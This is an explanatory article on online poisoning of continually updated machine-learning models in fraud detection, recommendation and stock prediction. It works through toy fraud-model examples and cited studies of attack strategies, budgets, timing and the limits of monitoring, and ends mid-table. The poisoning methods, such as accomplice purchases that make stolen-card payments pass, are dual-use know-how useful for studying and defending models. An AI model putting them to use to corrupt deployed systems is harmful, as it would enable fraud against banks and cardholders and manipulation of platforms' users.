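# Online poisoning of incrementally updated models in fraud detection, recommendation and stock prediction

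## How deployed models are updated and what poisoning means

Online poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model that keeps learning after deployment. The attacker adds or alters records in the data stream the model learns from, which shifts the model in the direction the attacker wants. Ordinary purchases, clicks or trades can be enough to do this without breaking into any system, because the operator stores them and trains the model on them.

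Models for fraud detection, recommendation and stock prediction are vulnerable to poisoning. A fraud model estimates how likely a payment is to be fraudulent, a recommendation model picks what a user sees next, and a stock model forecasts price movements. Each learns from records that pair an input with a label. The label is the outcome, for example that the payment was fraudulent, the user clicked, or the price rose two percent the next day.

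### Why the models have to keep changing

In all three fields, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes over time. Fraudsters change their methods, tastes shift and markets react to news. Researchers call this concept drift, which *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) defines as a change over time in P(y | x), the probability of a label y given an input x. In fraud, according to the survey *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025), drift can be sudden, as when new tactics appear overnight after a policy change, or gradual, as when fraudsters adapt their methods over months without any immediate sign in the model's results. Drift can also recur, as fraud patterns do each Black Friday. For recommendation, Dasari's example is user preferences that shift over weeks. Stock data seem to mix predictable, recurring drift with drift that nobody can foresee, according to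 *Incremental Learning of Stock Trends via Meta-Learning with Dynamic Adaptation* (2024).

Data can also change without concept drift. Dasari examined IEEE-CIS, a public fraud dataset with 590,000 transactions, and found that 190 of its 428 features had shifted between the first half and the second. A model trained on earlier data nevertheless did not get consistently worse on later data. The relationship between the features and fraud had mostly stayed the same. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) describes a different case, in which an operator revises its own definition of fraud, or of a good recommendation, and the old model goes out of date although nobody outside has changed their behaviour.

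### Three ways to update a model

The most thorough way to update a deployed model is full retraining, which means training it from scratch on the whole stored dataset. A team may do this when it judges the model out of date, or when a drift detector (a program that monitors the data for change) raises an alarm.

In periodic retraining, the operator adds recent records to the dataset and trains the model again on a schedule, such as every night or every month. Operators differ in how much old data they keep. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) distinguishes a full-history approach, where the dataset only grows, from a sliding window, which drops the oldest records. Training on a sliding window takes less computation, and each recent record makes up a larger share of the training data.

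An incremental update starts from the model's current parameters and adjusts them using only new data. Earlier data affects the result only through those starting parameters.

Incremental updating can save a lot of computing time. In *DoubleAdapt*, Zhao, Kong and Shen (2023) compared the methods on the 300 largest stocks of the Chinese A-share market, with an update every 20 trading days over a test period from January 2017 to July 2020. For one type of neural network, periodic retraining on the whole history took 6,064 seconds of computing, while plain incremental updating took 58 seconds. Accuracy hardly differed, with an average correlation between predicted and actual price changes of 0.0629 for retraining and 0.0633 for incremental updates. On a second set of 500 smaller companies, retraining did better, at 0.0669 against 0.0637. The advantage of plain incremental updates in that experiment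 was therefore mostly the shorter computing time, and the researchers warn that after an abrupt market shift the latest month of data can mislead the model.

Dasari's results make a stronger case on accuracy, but under easier conditions. The table gives accuracy after the drift began for a frozen model, a periodically retrained model, and a model that was updated incrementally after every record but never retrained.

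| Dataset | Frozen | Periodic retraining | Incremental updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 50.5% | 65.8% | 77.4% |
| Network intrusion (LUFlow) | 28.7% | 84.4% | 96.0% |
| Loan default (LendingClub) | 48.9% | 70.4% | 71.5% |

These figures should be discounted somewhat because the model was linear, every label arrived immediately, and Dasari added artificial drift to the two real datasets. The periodic retraining also used only a buffer of recent records, not the full history. On the loan data, the closest of the three datasets to fraud, the advantage over periodic retraining falls to about one percentage point.

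The choice of method does not determine how quickly new data take effect. The stock models in DoubleAdapt learned incrementally but still waited 20 trading days between updates. The update interval is the time between the arrival of new data and their effect on the deployed model. It includes training and deployment, during which the old model keeps serving predictions. Labels often take further time to arrive, a wait known as label delay. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and Yang, 2025), a paper from American Express, points out that much research on drift assumes true labels are available straight after each prediction, which is often not the case in large periodic systems. A stock model that forecasts the next day's price change gets its label after one day, but a fraud model may not get one until a cardholder notices the payment and complains.

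### One incremental update by hand

The simplest incremental method is online gradient descent, which changes the model once for each new record. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, write the step with an extra term that keeps the weights small, and with a step size that usually shrinks over time. Stripped of both, it is:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇L(w(t); x(t), y(t))

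Here w(t) holds the model's weights at step t, and x(t) and y(t) are the input and label of the new record. L is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Its gradient ∇L points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so the update subtracts it to move the weights the opposite way. The learning rate η scales how far they move.

A simple fraud model might have two features. The first, x₁, is the amount by which a payment exceeds the customer's usual spending, in hundreds of pounds. The second, x₂, is +1 if the payment comes from a device that is new to the bank and −1 if the device is familiar. The label y is +1 for fraud and −1 for a legitimate payment. A logistic model multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results to get a score s, and converts the score into a probability of fraud, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Its loss is log(1 + e^(−ys)), and the gradient of that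 loss with respect to the weights is −y(1 − q)x, where q is the probability the model gave the true label. The weights therefore change a lot after a badly wrong prediction and very little after a good one.

Suppose the weights are (0.8, 1.2) and η is 0.1. A payment arrives that is £100 above the usual amount and comes from a new device, so x = (1, 1).

- The score is 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.0, and the probability of fraud is 0.881.
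- The label arrives: the payment was legitimate, y = −1. The model had given that outcome a probability of q = 0.119.
- The gradient is (1 − 0.119) × (1, 1) = (0.881, 0.881).
- The new weights are (0.8 − 0.088, 1.2 − 0.088) = (0.712, 1.112).

An identical payment would now score 1.824, giving a fraud probability of 0.861. One record has lowered that probability by two percentage points, and the update step did not check the new weights against older payments.

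### Poisoning and evasion

The same payment shows the difference between the two main kinds of attack. Suppose the bank blocks any payment with a fraud probability above 0.5. If a thief with a stolen card tried to make this payment, (1, 1), while the weights were still (0.8, 1.2), the bank would block it.

In evasion, the attacker crafts an input that the model misclassifies, without changing the model's weights. The thief might make the new device look like the cardholder's own. The input then becomes (1, −1), the score drops to −0.4 and the probability to 0.40, and the payment goes through.

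In poisoning, the attacker changes the model. An accomplice with an honest account makes real payments of the form (1, 1), nobody disputes them, and the bank trains on them as legitimate. Fifteen such payments, with no other records between them, bring the fraud probability for that input just under 0.5. The thief's payment now passes without any disguise, and so does any similar payment from anyone else. The attack also lowers the weight on the amount from 0.8 to about −0.25, so larger sums now reduce the fraud probability. A payment £300 above the usual level from a new device had a fraud probability of 97 percent before the attack and has 36 percent after it. Fifteen is a toy number, because in a real stream other customers' records would arrive in between and pull the weights back.

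*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes poisoning, which happens during training, from evasion, which happens once the trained model is in use. Timing no longer separates the two when a model trains while in use. If a fraudulent payment evades the model and the cardholder never notices, the payment may enter the training data labelled "legitimate" and so poison the next update. A more reliable test, used in *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), is whether the attacker influences what the model learns. The paper calls attacks that do so causative and the rest exploratory.

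Barreno and colleagues also explained why poisoning and concept drift are hard to distinguish. Many learning methods assume that training data and later data come from the same distribution. Real data often violates that assumption without any attack, and an attacker with some control over the data can violate it at will. Fifteen honest customers who had just bought new phones could have produced the same fifteen records as the accomplice, and in that case the bank would want the model to adapt to them.

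### What the attacker wants, can place and knows

Some attackers want to make a model so unreliable that its operator gives up on it. Others want it to make a specific error but otherwise work normally, since that draws less attention. For example, a thief wants a fraud detector to accept fraud as legitimate, while a merchant might want it to block a competitor's honest customers. Zhao and colleagues list backdoors as a further aim, where the model errs only if the input contains a trigger that the attacker has planted in the training data.

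The attacker's budget is the amount of data they can insert, expressed as a number of records or a share of the training data. A count alone is a poor measure of difficulty, because the attacker's control over each record also varies. Barreno and colleagues note that an attacker often cannot choose the label, for instance when people label the data carefully by hand. The accomplice in the payment example could not assign the label "legitimate" directly and had to make real purchases to get it.

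A white-box attacker knows the model fully, including its parameters and training data. A grey-box attacker knows part of this, perhaps the architecture but not the exact parameters. A black-box attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs, and typically builds a surrogate model, an imitation of the target, to test records on. Zhao and colleagues concede that white-box access is often unrealistic but defend assuming it as a way to measure the worst case. The assumption is even more demanding with a data stream, because a strict white-box attacker, such as the one Wang and Chaudhuri study, also knows the records that have yet to arrive.

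### From spam filters to data streams

Research on poisoning began with e-mail spam filters, which were among the first widely used programs to learn from material that strangers could send them. By 2004, researchers were testing whether extra words in a spam message could corrupt a filter. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes attacks on SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. The paper assumes that an organisation retrains the filter periodically, for example every week, on all the mail its staff receive.

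SpamBayes scores each word by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. The attacker sends messages that contain a whole dictionary. The organisation correctly labels them as spam, and after the next retraining the filter treats thousands of ordinary words as signs of spam and starts to block legitimate mail. With 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, about one percent, most users would have gained nothing from using the filter. The researchers acknowledge that this percentage somewhat understates the amount of attack text, since at two percent of the messages, the attack mail held more than six times as many words as all the other mail together. A narrower version aimed to block one particular message, such as a rival's bid for a contract, by using words the attacker expected it to contain. The experiments trained filters on contaminated collections of mail and did not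 follow one filter through successive updates.

Barreno and colleagues later described the reverse attack, which gets spam through. Before a campaign with the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!", the spammer sends harmless mail that reads "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only counts words cannot distinguish the two. They wrote that the spammer's main difficulty is making sure the filter retrains on the harmless version before the campaign starts. The spammer therefore has to account for the filter's update interval.

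Most research over the following decade dealt with models trained once on a fixed dataset. In 2018 Wang and Chaudhuri formalised the streaming case as an optimisation problem over which records to alter. In 2025 Zhao and colleagues named fraud detection, personalised recommendation and stock market prediction as applications where models learn in real time, and listed attacks on models updated incrementally, without complete retraining, as future work. Some work on such attacks already existed, and their survey describes one on real-time data streams that builds up over many updates. They also write that continually updated models resist traditional poisoning better than models with a fixed training set, but they cite no experiment to support this.

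## What changes for an attacker when a model learns from live data

When a model is continually updated, the honest data that arrive after a one-time poisoning attack gradually reduce the damage. To that extent, Zhao and colleagues are right that continually updated models resist traditional poisoning better. But an attacker who keeps using the service benefits from the updates, because they can add records for as long as the model runs, choose when to add them and see how the model responds.

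### Ordinary use as the way in

An attacker who wants to poison a model trained only once has to reach the data before training starts. A model that learns from live data keeps taking in new records, which an attacker can supply through an ordinary account. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, warns in its undated AI governance framework that fraudsters can skew credit scoring or trading models by feeding misleading information to systems that learn continuously without adequate checks. The framework lists risks and names no incident in which this happened.

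Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI, divide the life of a financial model into three stages. In training and updating, the model gets its parameters from data. In deployment and inference, it scores new inputs. Operation, monitoring and feedback covers the people and software around the running model. The survey sorts 17 types of attack into these stages and puts six of them in training and updating. Three of the six tamper with the parameter updates that institutions exchange when they train a shared model together, which a mere customer cannot do. The other three tamper with data:

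| Type of poisoning | What the attacker changes | Access the attacker needs | Survey's risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-level | Labels of existing records | The stored data, or whoever labels it | Medium |
| Feature-level | Inputs of existing records | The systems that prepare data for the model | High |
| Instance-level | Adds whole records | A way to add a few records while the model keeps retraining | Very high |

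An ordinary account gives an attacker instance-level access, the type rated most dangerous in the survey. That rating is the researchers' judgement, and little of the evidence behind it comes from models that learn from live data. Of the four studies discussed under this heading, two planted records in a fixed set of training images and one forged user interactions for a recommender of cloud services. Only the fourth, by Zhan and colleagues (2024), followed a model through successive incremental updates. According to the survey, the attacker added a few malicious records in each round. The model's error rate was 0 percent at round 1, 0.21 percent at round 5, 0.73 percent at round 10 and 30 percent at round 15. An operator who looked only at the error rate would have seen little change for the first ten rounds. Zeng and colleagues write that the method transfers to credit and fraud models,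 but the figures come from synthetic data with two input features.

### One record can deceive the model and then train it

A disguised payment that nobody reports is both evasion and poisoning, although the survey places evasion in the deployment stage and poisoning in the training stage. In the bank's model, with weights (0.8, 1.2), a payment from a familiar-looking device passes if 0.8x₁ − 1.2 is zero or less, so a thief can spend up to £150 more than the customer usually spends. Suppose the thief spends £100 more, as before, and the payment goes through.

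The label now decides which way the model moves:

- If the cardholder never notices, the bank trains on the payment as legitimate. The weights become (0.760, 1.240), and the next disguised payment can be up to £163 above the usual amount.
- If the cardholder complains, the bank trains on it as fraud. The weights become (0.860, 1.140), and the limit falls to £133.

An unnoticed theft therefore makes the next one slightly easier. This costs the thief nothing extra, whereas an accomplice who poisons the model with legitimate purchases has to pay for them.

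Zeng and colleagues describe the general pattern in which financial systems keep feeding a model's outputs back in as later inputs, so small errors can persist and grow. Their classification has no separate category for this pattern, and none of its stages covers how a wrong decision leads to a wrong label. Under monitoring and feedback, they list only malicious instructions to language models and faked faces for identity checks.

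### How many bad records it takes

How far one record moves a model depends on how much weight the model gives to new data. The simplest case is a running average, such as a bank might keep of a customer's spending:

m(t) = (1 − η)m(t−1) + ηx(t)

Here x(t) is the new record and m(t) is the average once that record is included. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) derives this rule from online gradient descent, using half the squared distance between the average and the new record as the loss. The rule is therefore the same kind of update as in the fraud model, with a single parameter.

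With η = 0.01, a new record has a weight of 0.01. In an ordinary average over 100,000 stored records, its weight is 0.00001, a thousand times less.

Suppose an attacker controls 5 percent of the records and shifts each of them by an amount d. The average over the stored dataset then moves by 0.05d. In the running average, the expected shift s grows with every record:

s(t) = 0.99s(t−1) + 0.01 × 0.05d

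If the shift starts at zero, then after t records it is s(t) = 0.05d(1 − 0.99^t), which rises towards a limit of 0.05d. Since 0.99^300 is about 0.05, the shift reaches about 95 percent of that limit after 300 records.

| | Running average, η = 0.01 | Average over 100,000 stored records |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of one new record | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Expected shift at a 5 percent share | Tends to 0.05d | 0.05d |
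| Malicious records needed | About 15, among 300 | About 5,000 |
| Honest records that halve the shift after the attack | About 69 | About 100,000, if the dataset keeps growing |

Updating lowers the number of malicious records the attacker needs, but they must still make up one record in twenty. How hard that is depends on how much traffic everyone else sends. A service that takes in a million records a day receives 300 in about 26 seconds. Fifteen malicious records in that time are enough to move the average, but holding it there all day takes 50,000.

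An attacker also needs more malicious records the longer the attack lasts, so incremental updating mainly helps with short attacks. Maintaining the shift over 100,000 records takes 5,000 malicious ones, as many as the stored dataset required.

Bose and colleagues also express the attacker's budget as a share. In their model, each incoming record is malicious with a fixed probability. Their tests on image data used shares from 1 to 5 percent and updated the model after each record. They also tested a linear model that rates chatbot answers. The operator's settings for the learning rate and for the term that keeps weights small affected how well this model resisted poisoning, and poor settings left it vulnerable.

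The share of data an attacker has poisoned means little unless it is clear which records are counted. In a simulation in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained an image model through 20,000 incremental updates on clean batches of 100 images, then through 1,000 updates in which the attacker altered every image. The attacker therefore altered 4.76 percent of the records across all the updates, but 100 percent of those in the last 1,000. The recent share is more informative for a model that forgets old data quickly.

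### Poison fades where honest data reach it

A running average recovers quickly from poisoning because every legitimate record moves its only parameter back toward the correct value. A model with several weights may recover only partly.

In the fraud model, the score for a payment of the form (1, 1), which is £100 above usual and from a new device, is the sum of the two weights. The accomplice's purchases lower that sum until the bank lets such payments through. Suppose the attack then stops, and honest customers make many payments of the form (1, −1), which are also £100 above usual but from familiar devices. Each update moves the weights along (1, −1), which adds to one weight exactly what it subtracts from the other, so the sum stays the same however many of these payments arrive. Only other records, such as cardholders' reports of fraud from new devices, can raise the sum again.

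The regularization term that Wang and Chaudhuri include to keep weights small would gradually reduce the poison's effect without such records. But it pulls all weights towards zero and does not restore their values from before the attack.

An attacker can renew poisoned data less often where honest users add little data, because there is less new data to correct the model. Honest ratings may correct a recommender's false estimate for a popular film within minutes, while a false estimate for an obscure film may last for months.

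### The order of records matters

Arrival order affects the running average, unlike an average over a stored dataset, because a record that arrived k records ago has a weight of 0.01 × 0.99^k. Fifteen malicious records in a row shift the running average by 0.14d, almost three times as much as fifteen spread over 300 records. After 300 honest records, only 0.007d of that shift remains. An attacker with few records can therefore concentrate them just before the moment that matters. This also makes the attack easier to notice, because all the traffic during that time is malicious.

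Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) tested where in a stream an attack does the most damage. Their linear classifiers updated incrementally after each of 400 records, and the attacker knew the whole stream. They compared an attacker who cared only about the final model with one who wanted the model to be wrong throughout the stream. They liken the second aim to attacking a tool that predicts stock prices.

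When the learning rate stayed constant or shrank slowly, changing records near the end of the stream damaged the final model most. Attacks meant to damage the model throughout mostly changed records near the start, although one method spread its changes more evenly on image data. When the learning rate shrank fast, both kinds of attack concentrated on the start, because the first updates were by far the largest. Models with a fast-shrinking rate were also the easiest to poison, which the researchers suspect is because so much depended on a few early records.

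The results for a constant learning rate are probably the most relevant to fraud, recommendation and stocks, since a model whose updates shrink towards zero cannot follow concept drift. With a constant rate, a thief who plans one night of fraud would poison the model shortly beforehand, while a seller who wants a recommender to favour a product all month would start early and keep poisoning it.

How precisely an attacker can exploit the order of the training data depends on how the operator updates the model. Pang and colleagues note that training on a stored dataset usually takes the data in random order, so the attacker cannot count on any sequence. If an operator shuffles each day's records and updates the model once a night, the attacker can choose only which day's batch a record joins. Label delay adds more uncertainty. If a bank waits for complaints before it trains on a payment, an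 attacker who times the payment still cannot control when the model learns from it.

### The attacker can watch each update but not the future

An attacker who poisons a stored dataset must choose every record before training begins. With a live model, the attacker can add a few records, wait for the update, check the result and adjust. In the payment example, the thief can send a test payment after every few purchases by the accomplice, who stops buying once a test payment goes through. Testing helps because nobody outside the bank knows how many honest payments arrived between the accomplice's purchases.

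How much an attacker can see of the model varies greatly. Bose and colleagues give their attacker the full history of the model's parameters. They concede that this may seem unrealistic, but they want guarantees against the worst case, and they argue that an attacker with enough side knowledge can infer hidden parameters from a model's predictions. In fraud detection, a thief sees only whether a payment goes through. The update interval also limits how often an attacker can observe a change. A stock model that updates every 20 trading days, like those in DoubleAdapt, changes only about twelve times a year.

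An attacker on a data stream cannot see later records. *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) explains that the attacker therefore has to predict both the future data and the future states of the model, including the effects of the attacker's own records. In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019) measured how much this handicaps the attacker. Their model estimated the centres of two clusters of numbers, around −1 and +1, and updated after every record with a learning rate of η = 0.01. Its estimates started at −2 and +2. The attacker could alter each record as it arrived and wanted to push the estimates to −3 and +3, further from the true centres.

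Each attacker's score combined the model's distance from the attacker's target with the size of the alterations, summed over 500 records. Later records counted for less, and a lower score was better for the attacker.

| Attacker | Cost |
|---|---|
| Makes no changes | 3,643 |
| Sees the current model and considers only the current record | 3,372 |
| Sees the current model and plans ahead from past records | 1,265 |
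| Knows all future records | 1,256 |

An attacker who could see the model but did not plan ahead lowered the cost of the attack by only 7 percent. Planning ahead increased the reduction to 65 percent, and also knowing the future data added almost nothing. The planning attacker made large alterations early to bring the model close to the target, then needed only small ones to keep it there.

Two features of the experiment favoured the attacker who planned ahead. The attacker could alter every record, which no ordinary customer can do, and the records came from a distribution that never changed, so past data were a good guide to future data. The researchers repeated the test on ten real datasets with similar results, but they drew the records from each dataset at random, so those streams had no drift either. In a market or payment network that does drift, not knowing the future would probably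 reduce an attacker's success more, but the study did not measure how much more.

Speed is a problem for the attacker too. On the real datasets, the researchers gave the planner up to 24 hours to process 300 records, or nearly five minutes per record. Records in a busy payment stream would arrive faster than that, but an attack rule trained once in advance did almost as well on most of the datasets.

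### Less time to inspect, and less to rebuild from

With full retraining, the operator has a complete dataset to check and can keep the old model running until someone has compared it with the new one. With incremental updates, a record may change the deployed model before anyone looks at it. Zhao and colleagues consider it impractical to inspect every sample even in a stored dataset, because there are too many and they vary too much. In a live stream, the operator would also have to inspect each record before the model learned from it.

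Pang and colleagues suggest that services which must update quickly may save computation by falling back on simple checks, such as monitoring the model's accuracy. In their image experiment, accuracy stayed within a normal range during 1,000 updates on altered images, then fell from 82.09 to 27.66 percent after one further update on a clean batch. An operator watching accuracy would have had no warning and no time to step in. Without the preparatory updates, a single poisoned batch lowered accuracy only from 83.38 to 72.07 percent. The simulated attacker had full knowledge of the model and controlled every image in the preparatory phase, so the result shows what is possible under extreme conditions, not what a customer of a bank or a shop could do.

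Small shifts are also harder to detect in a model that adapts quickly. Suppose single records vary independently with a standard deviation of σ. The running average with η = 0.01 then fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.07σ even without an attack. If the attacker controls 5 percent of the records and shifts each by σ, the average moves by 0.05σ, which is within its normal fluctuation. The average over 100,000 stored records has a standard deviation of only 0.003σ, so the same shift would stand out. An operator can look for a lasting shift by comparing many successive values of the running average, but a short attack may be over before enough values accumulate. Filters that reject outliers can check each record as it arrives, but they only limit how far each accepted record can move the model.

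An operator who discovers an attack may have no clean data to retrain on. One who updates incrementally may have kept little besides the current parameters. A buffer of recent records, like the one Dasari used for periodic retraining, may consist mostly of data from the period of the attack. A full history also contains the malicious records, which look like ordinary purchases or clicks. Restoring a saved model helps only if it was saved before the attack.

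Even with a list of the malicious records, the operator cannot always subtract their effect. This is easy for the running average, because shifting a record by d changes the average by 0.01 × 0.99^k × d after k further records. In the fraud model, each update depends on the current weights, so a malicious record that changes the weights also alters every later update. Wang and Chaudhuri's formula for a record's influence on a later model is therefore a long product, with a factor for each update in between. To correct the model exactly, the operator would have to restore the weights from before the attack and replay the stream without the malicious records, which requires having saved both the weights and the stream.

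### Who sets the label

Where a record's label comes from also affects whether an attacker can put a useful record into the stream, and this source differs greatly between fraud detection, recommendation and stock prediction.

| Field | Who or what sets the label | What an attacker can control |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | The bank's decision, or a cardholder's later complaint | Many details of the payment; the label only indirectly, through purchases that nobody disputes or through false complaints |
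| Recommendation | The user's own click | Both the input and the label, for every account the attacker runs |
| Stock prediction | The later market price | Some inputs, such as posts or orders; the label only by moving the price or corrupting a data feed |

Recommendation gives the attacker the most control. Someone who runs a fake account chooses both which item to open and whether to click, and the label is available immediately. A bank can ask a cardholder whether a payment was genuine, but a recommendation platform has no independent source to check the label against. It has to judge whether the account is real, so the attacker is limited mainly by how many accounts can pass for real users.

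In fraud detection, other people can affect the labels the model learns from. The thief decides how much to spend and how to disguise the device, but the victim may complain weeks later, which changes the label from "legitimate" to "fraud". Accomplices avoid this by using their own cards. They can also make honest purchases and then falsely dispute them, so that legitimate transactions are labelled as fraud. FINOS mentions a more direct method, changing the labels of fraudulent transactions to "legitimate", but that requires access to the bank's data.

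When the bank uses its own decisions as labels, the model's mistakes can become training data. If the bank blocks an honest payment and records it as fraud, the next update makes the bank more likely to block similar payments. An attacker who wants the bank to turn away a competitor's customers could exploit this by making a few of those customers' payments look suspicious.

The label is hardest to falsify in stock prediction because it comes from a public price that every firm trading the stock can see. To change that price, an attacker has to buy or sell enough to move the market, at the risk of losing money to traders who bet on the price returning. The attacker could instead corrupt a data feed, a risk that FINOS also lists, but the false price would reach only the firms that rely on that feed, and they could find the error by checking another source. Zeng and colleagues describe an experiment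 in which the attacker swapped "buy" and "sell" labels in a stored training set. An outside trader who faces a live model cannot edit its training data this way.

An attacker who cannot set a record's label can sometimes get the same effect by choosing its input. Wang and Chaudhuri note that in their linear models, a record with input x and label y causes exactly the same update as one with input −x and label −y. The same is true of the toy fraud model. Suppose an attacker wants it to become more suspicious of payments of the form (1, 1). The attacker could get such a payment recorded as fraud, or could make a legitimate payment of the form (−1, −1), which is £100 below usual and from a familiar device. Both change the weights in the same way. The second requires no deception about the label, so a correct label does not guarantee that a record is harmless. The substitution works less well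 in practice, because some real inputs have no opposite and the equivalence fails in most nonlinear models.

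## How poisoned records are chosen while the stream is running

An attacker poisoning a stream must choose which records to use and what values to give them. The best choice depends on how much the attacker knows about future records. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) studied an attacker who knows the whole stream in advance, while Zhang and colleagues (2019) studied one who sees each record only as it arrives. In both studies, the model updated incrementally after every record.

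### The problem for an attacker who knows the whole stream

Wang and Chaudhuri distinguish two aims. A semi-online attacker cares only about the final model, w(T), where T is the number of records in the stream. This fits an operator who trains a model on a stream and puts it to use afterwards. A fully online attacker cares about the model at every step, because the operator uses it while it learns. If f(w) measures how well a model with weights w serves the attacker, the aims are:

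- semi-online: maximise f(w(T))
- fully online: maximise f(w(1)) + f(w(2)) + … + f(w(T))

The attacker faces three constraints:

- The attacker may change at most K of the T records.
- Every changed record must stay within an allowed range. In the experiments each feature had to lie between −1 and 1, and the operator moved anything outside that range to the nearest allowed value. Otherwise a single enormous record could overturn the model.
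- The weights must follow from the records through online gradient descent, so the attacker cannot set them directly.

Both attackers know every record and its position, as well as the learning rate and any filter the operator uses. Their names describe only their goals. The fully online attacker in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019), by contrast, knows only the records that have arrived so far and can add new ones only at preset positions.

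In the experiments, f was the model's error rate. An error rate is hard to maximise step by step, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves every prediction the same, so the attacker can't tell which direction to move. Wang and Chaudhuri replaced it with a smooth measure, the logistic loss on 200 separate validation records. But a search for high loss can get stuck at a model that gives every input the same answer, so they reversed the labels of the validation records and searched for a stream that would make the model fit the reversed labels well. Against a fraud detector, this means aiming for a model that rates known frauds as legitimate and known legitimate payments as fraud.

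### How an early record affects later models

When an operator trains a model fully on a stored dataset, the result is the model with the lowest total loss. An attacker can calculate a record's effect from that condition alone, without following the training step by step. Incremental updates offer no such shortcut. The attacker has to follow the record's effect through every later update, using the chain rule:

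∂f/∂x(i) = ∂f/∂w(t) · ∂w(t)/∂w(t−1) · … · ∂w(i+2)/∂w(i+1) · ∂w(i+1)/∂x(i)

The rightmost factor is the change in the model when it learns from record i. Each middle factor carries that change through one later update. The leftmost factor converts the remaining change into a gain or loss for the attacker.

In the toy fraud model, each middle factor is I − ηp(1 − p)xxᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, x is the later record's input, and p is the fraud probability the model gives that record. A later record therefore shrinks an earlier change only in the direction of its own input, and shrinks it most when the prediction is most uncertain, with p near 0.5.

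The accomplice's first payment lowered the score for payments of the form (1, 1) by 0.176. As in the earlier example, honest payments of the form (1, −1) do not change this reduction. Another payment of the form (1, 1) shrinks it by two percent, to about 0.172. That payment's label makes no difference to this figure, because the label would have moved the unpoisoned model by nearly the same amount as the poisoned one.

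About thirty more payments of the form (1, 1) would halve the effect, if the fraud probability stayed near its current level.

To find the most useful record to change, an attacker needs this product for every record in the stream. Wang and Chaudhuri work backwards from the end, adding one factor for each earlier record, so a single pass gives every record's effect. The attacker then moves the chosen inputs a small step in the direction that increases f and recalculates, because the change has altered all the later weights. The attacker can leave the labels unchanged because flipping a label is equivalent to reversing the input in these models.

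### Three ways of choosing positions

An attacker who may change 40 of 400 records has roughly 10^55 sets of positions to choose from. Wang and Chaudhuri proposed three ways to narrow the search.

The incremental attack calculates the effect of every record, changes the one with the largest effect by a small step, and repeats until it uses up the budget or stops improving. It can pick any position in the stream, but it needs many rounds of calculation and can stop at a local optimum.

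The interval attack changes K consecutive records. It tries different starting points along the stream, optimises all K records together at each one, and keeps the most damaging block. This takes less computation, but it does the most damage to models close to the block, which is a drawback if the attacker cares about the whole stream.

The teach-and-reinforce attack uses a share α of its budget on the first records and spreads the rest evenly over the stream. With a budget of K = 40 records and α = 0.5, it changes the first 20 records and then every nineteenth one. The early changes teach the model the wrong rule, and the later ones stop clean records from correcting it. The researchers tried α = 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and kept the value that worked best.

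The attacks were tested on streams of 400 records from four datasets: synthetic points in two clusters, handwritten digits (1 versus 7), pictures of clothing (sandals versus boots) and spam e-mail. The model started from weights trained on separate data and was more than 90 percent accurate on each clean stream. Each result is an average over eight runs.

The incremental and interval attacks did the most damage to the final model, while teach-and-reinforce generally worked best against the model throughout the stream. All three were highly effective except on the synthetic data. The best of them also beat two simpler attackers. One designed records for a stored dataset and inserted them at random positions in the stream, and the other only flipped labels, either at the start of the stream, at the end or at random positions.

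The best value of α for teach-and-reinforce depended on the learning rate:

| Learning rate | Attack on the final model | Attack on the model throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.25 on images, 0.75 on synthetic data and spam |
| Slowly shrinking | 0 | 0 on images, 0.75 on synthetic data and spam |
| Fast-shrinking | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Over 400 records, the slowly shrinking rate falls to a twentieth of its initial value and the fast-shrinking rate to a four-hundredth. Because of this steeper fall, only the fast-shrinking rate favours early changes in an attack on the final model.

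When the researchers recorded which positions the interval attack chose, they let it change 10 percent of the stream for the two image datasets, 20 percent for spam and 40 percent for the synthetic data. An attacker with a few accounts at a bank would control far less of the stream.

### Poisoning as a control problem

Without knowledge of later records, the attacker cannot calculate the chain of effects in advance. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat poisoning as a problem of control, like steering a vehicle whose path also depends on unpredictable wind. At each step a record z(t) arrives from a fixed distribution, the attacker replaces it with a(t), and the model updates on a(t). The parts of the problem are:

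- State: the current model together with the record that has just arrived. The attacker needs both, because the size of an alteration depends on what the record was.
- Action: the altered record.
- Cost of one step: λ × (distance from the attacker's goal) + (size of the alteration). The weight λ sets how much the attacker cares about the goal compared with the effort or risk of altering data.

The attacker wants the lowest total cost, counting each step slightly less than the one before:

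J = g(0) + γg(1) + γ²g(2) + …

Here g(t) is the cost of step t, and the experiments used γ = 0.99. The attacker can aim for a particular set of weights, any model far from the correct one, or an error on one specific input.

The greedy attacker, who minimised only the cost of the current step, did little better than no attack. A running average with the settings of the synthetic experiment (η = 0.01, λ = 10) helps explain why. Suppose honest records average 1, the attacker wants the running average to be 3, and both parts of the cost are squared distances. When the average is at 2, the greedy attacker raises the current record by only about 0.1, because raising it further would increase the total cost of that step. This change lifts the average by about 0.001, while the honest part of the record pulls it down by about 0.01.

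The greedy attacker ignores the fact that the lift lasts. Each later update keeps 99 percent of it, and each later step counts for 99 percent of the one before, so the total benefit is about 50 times the immediate one. An attacker who takes this into account makes alterations about 50 times as large at the same distance from the goal. If random variation between records is left out, the three strategies eventually settle at these values:

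| Strategy | Alteration per record | Running average | Cost per record |
|---|---|---|---|
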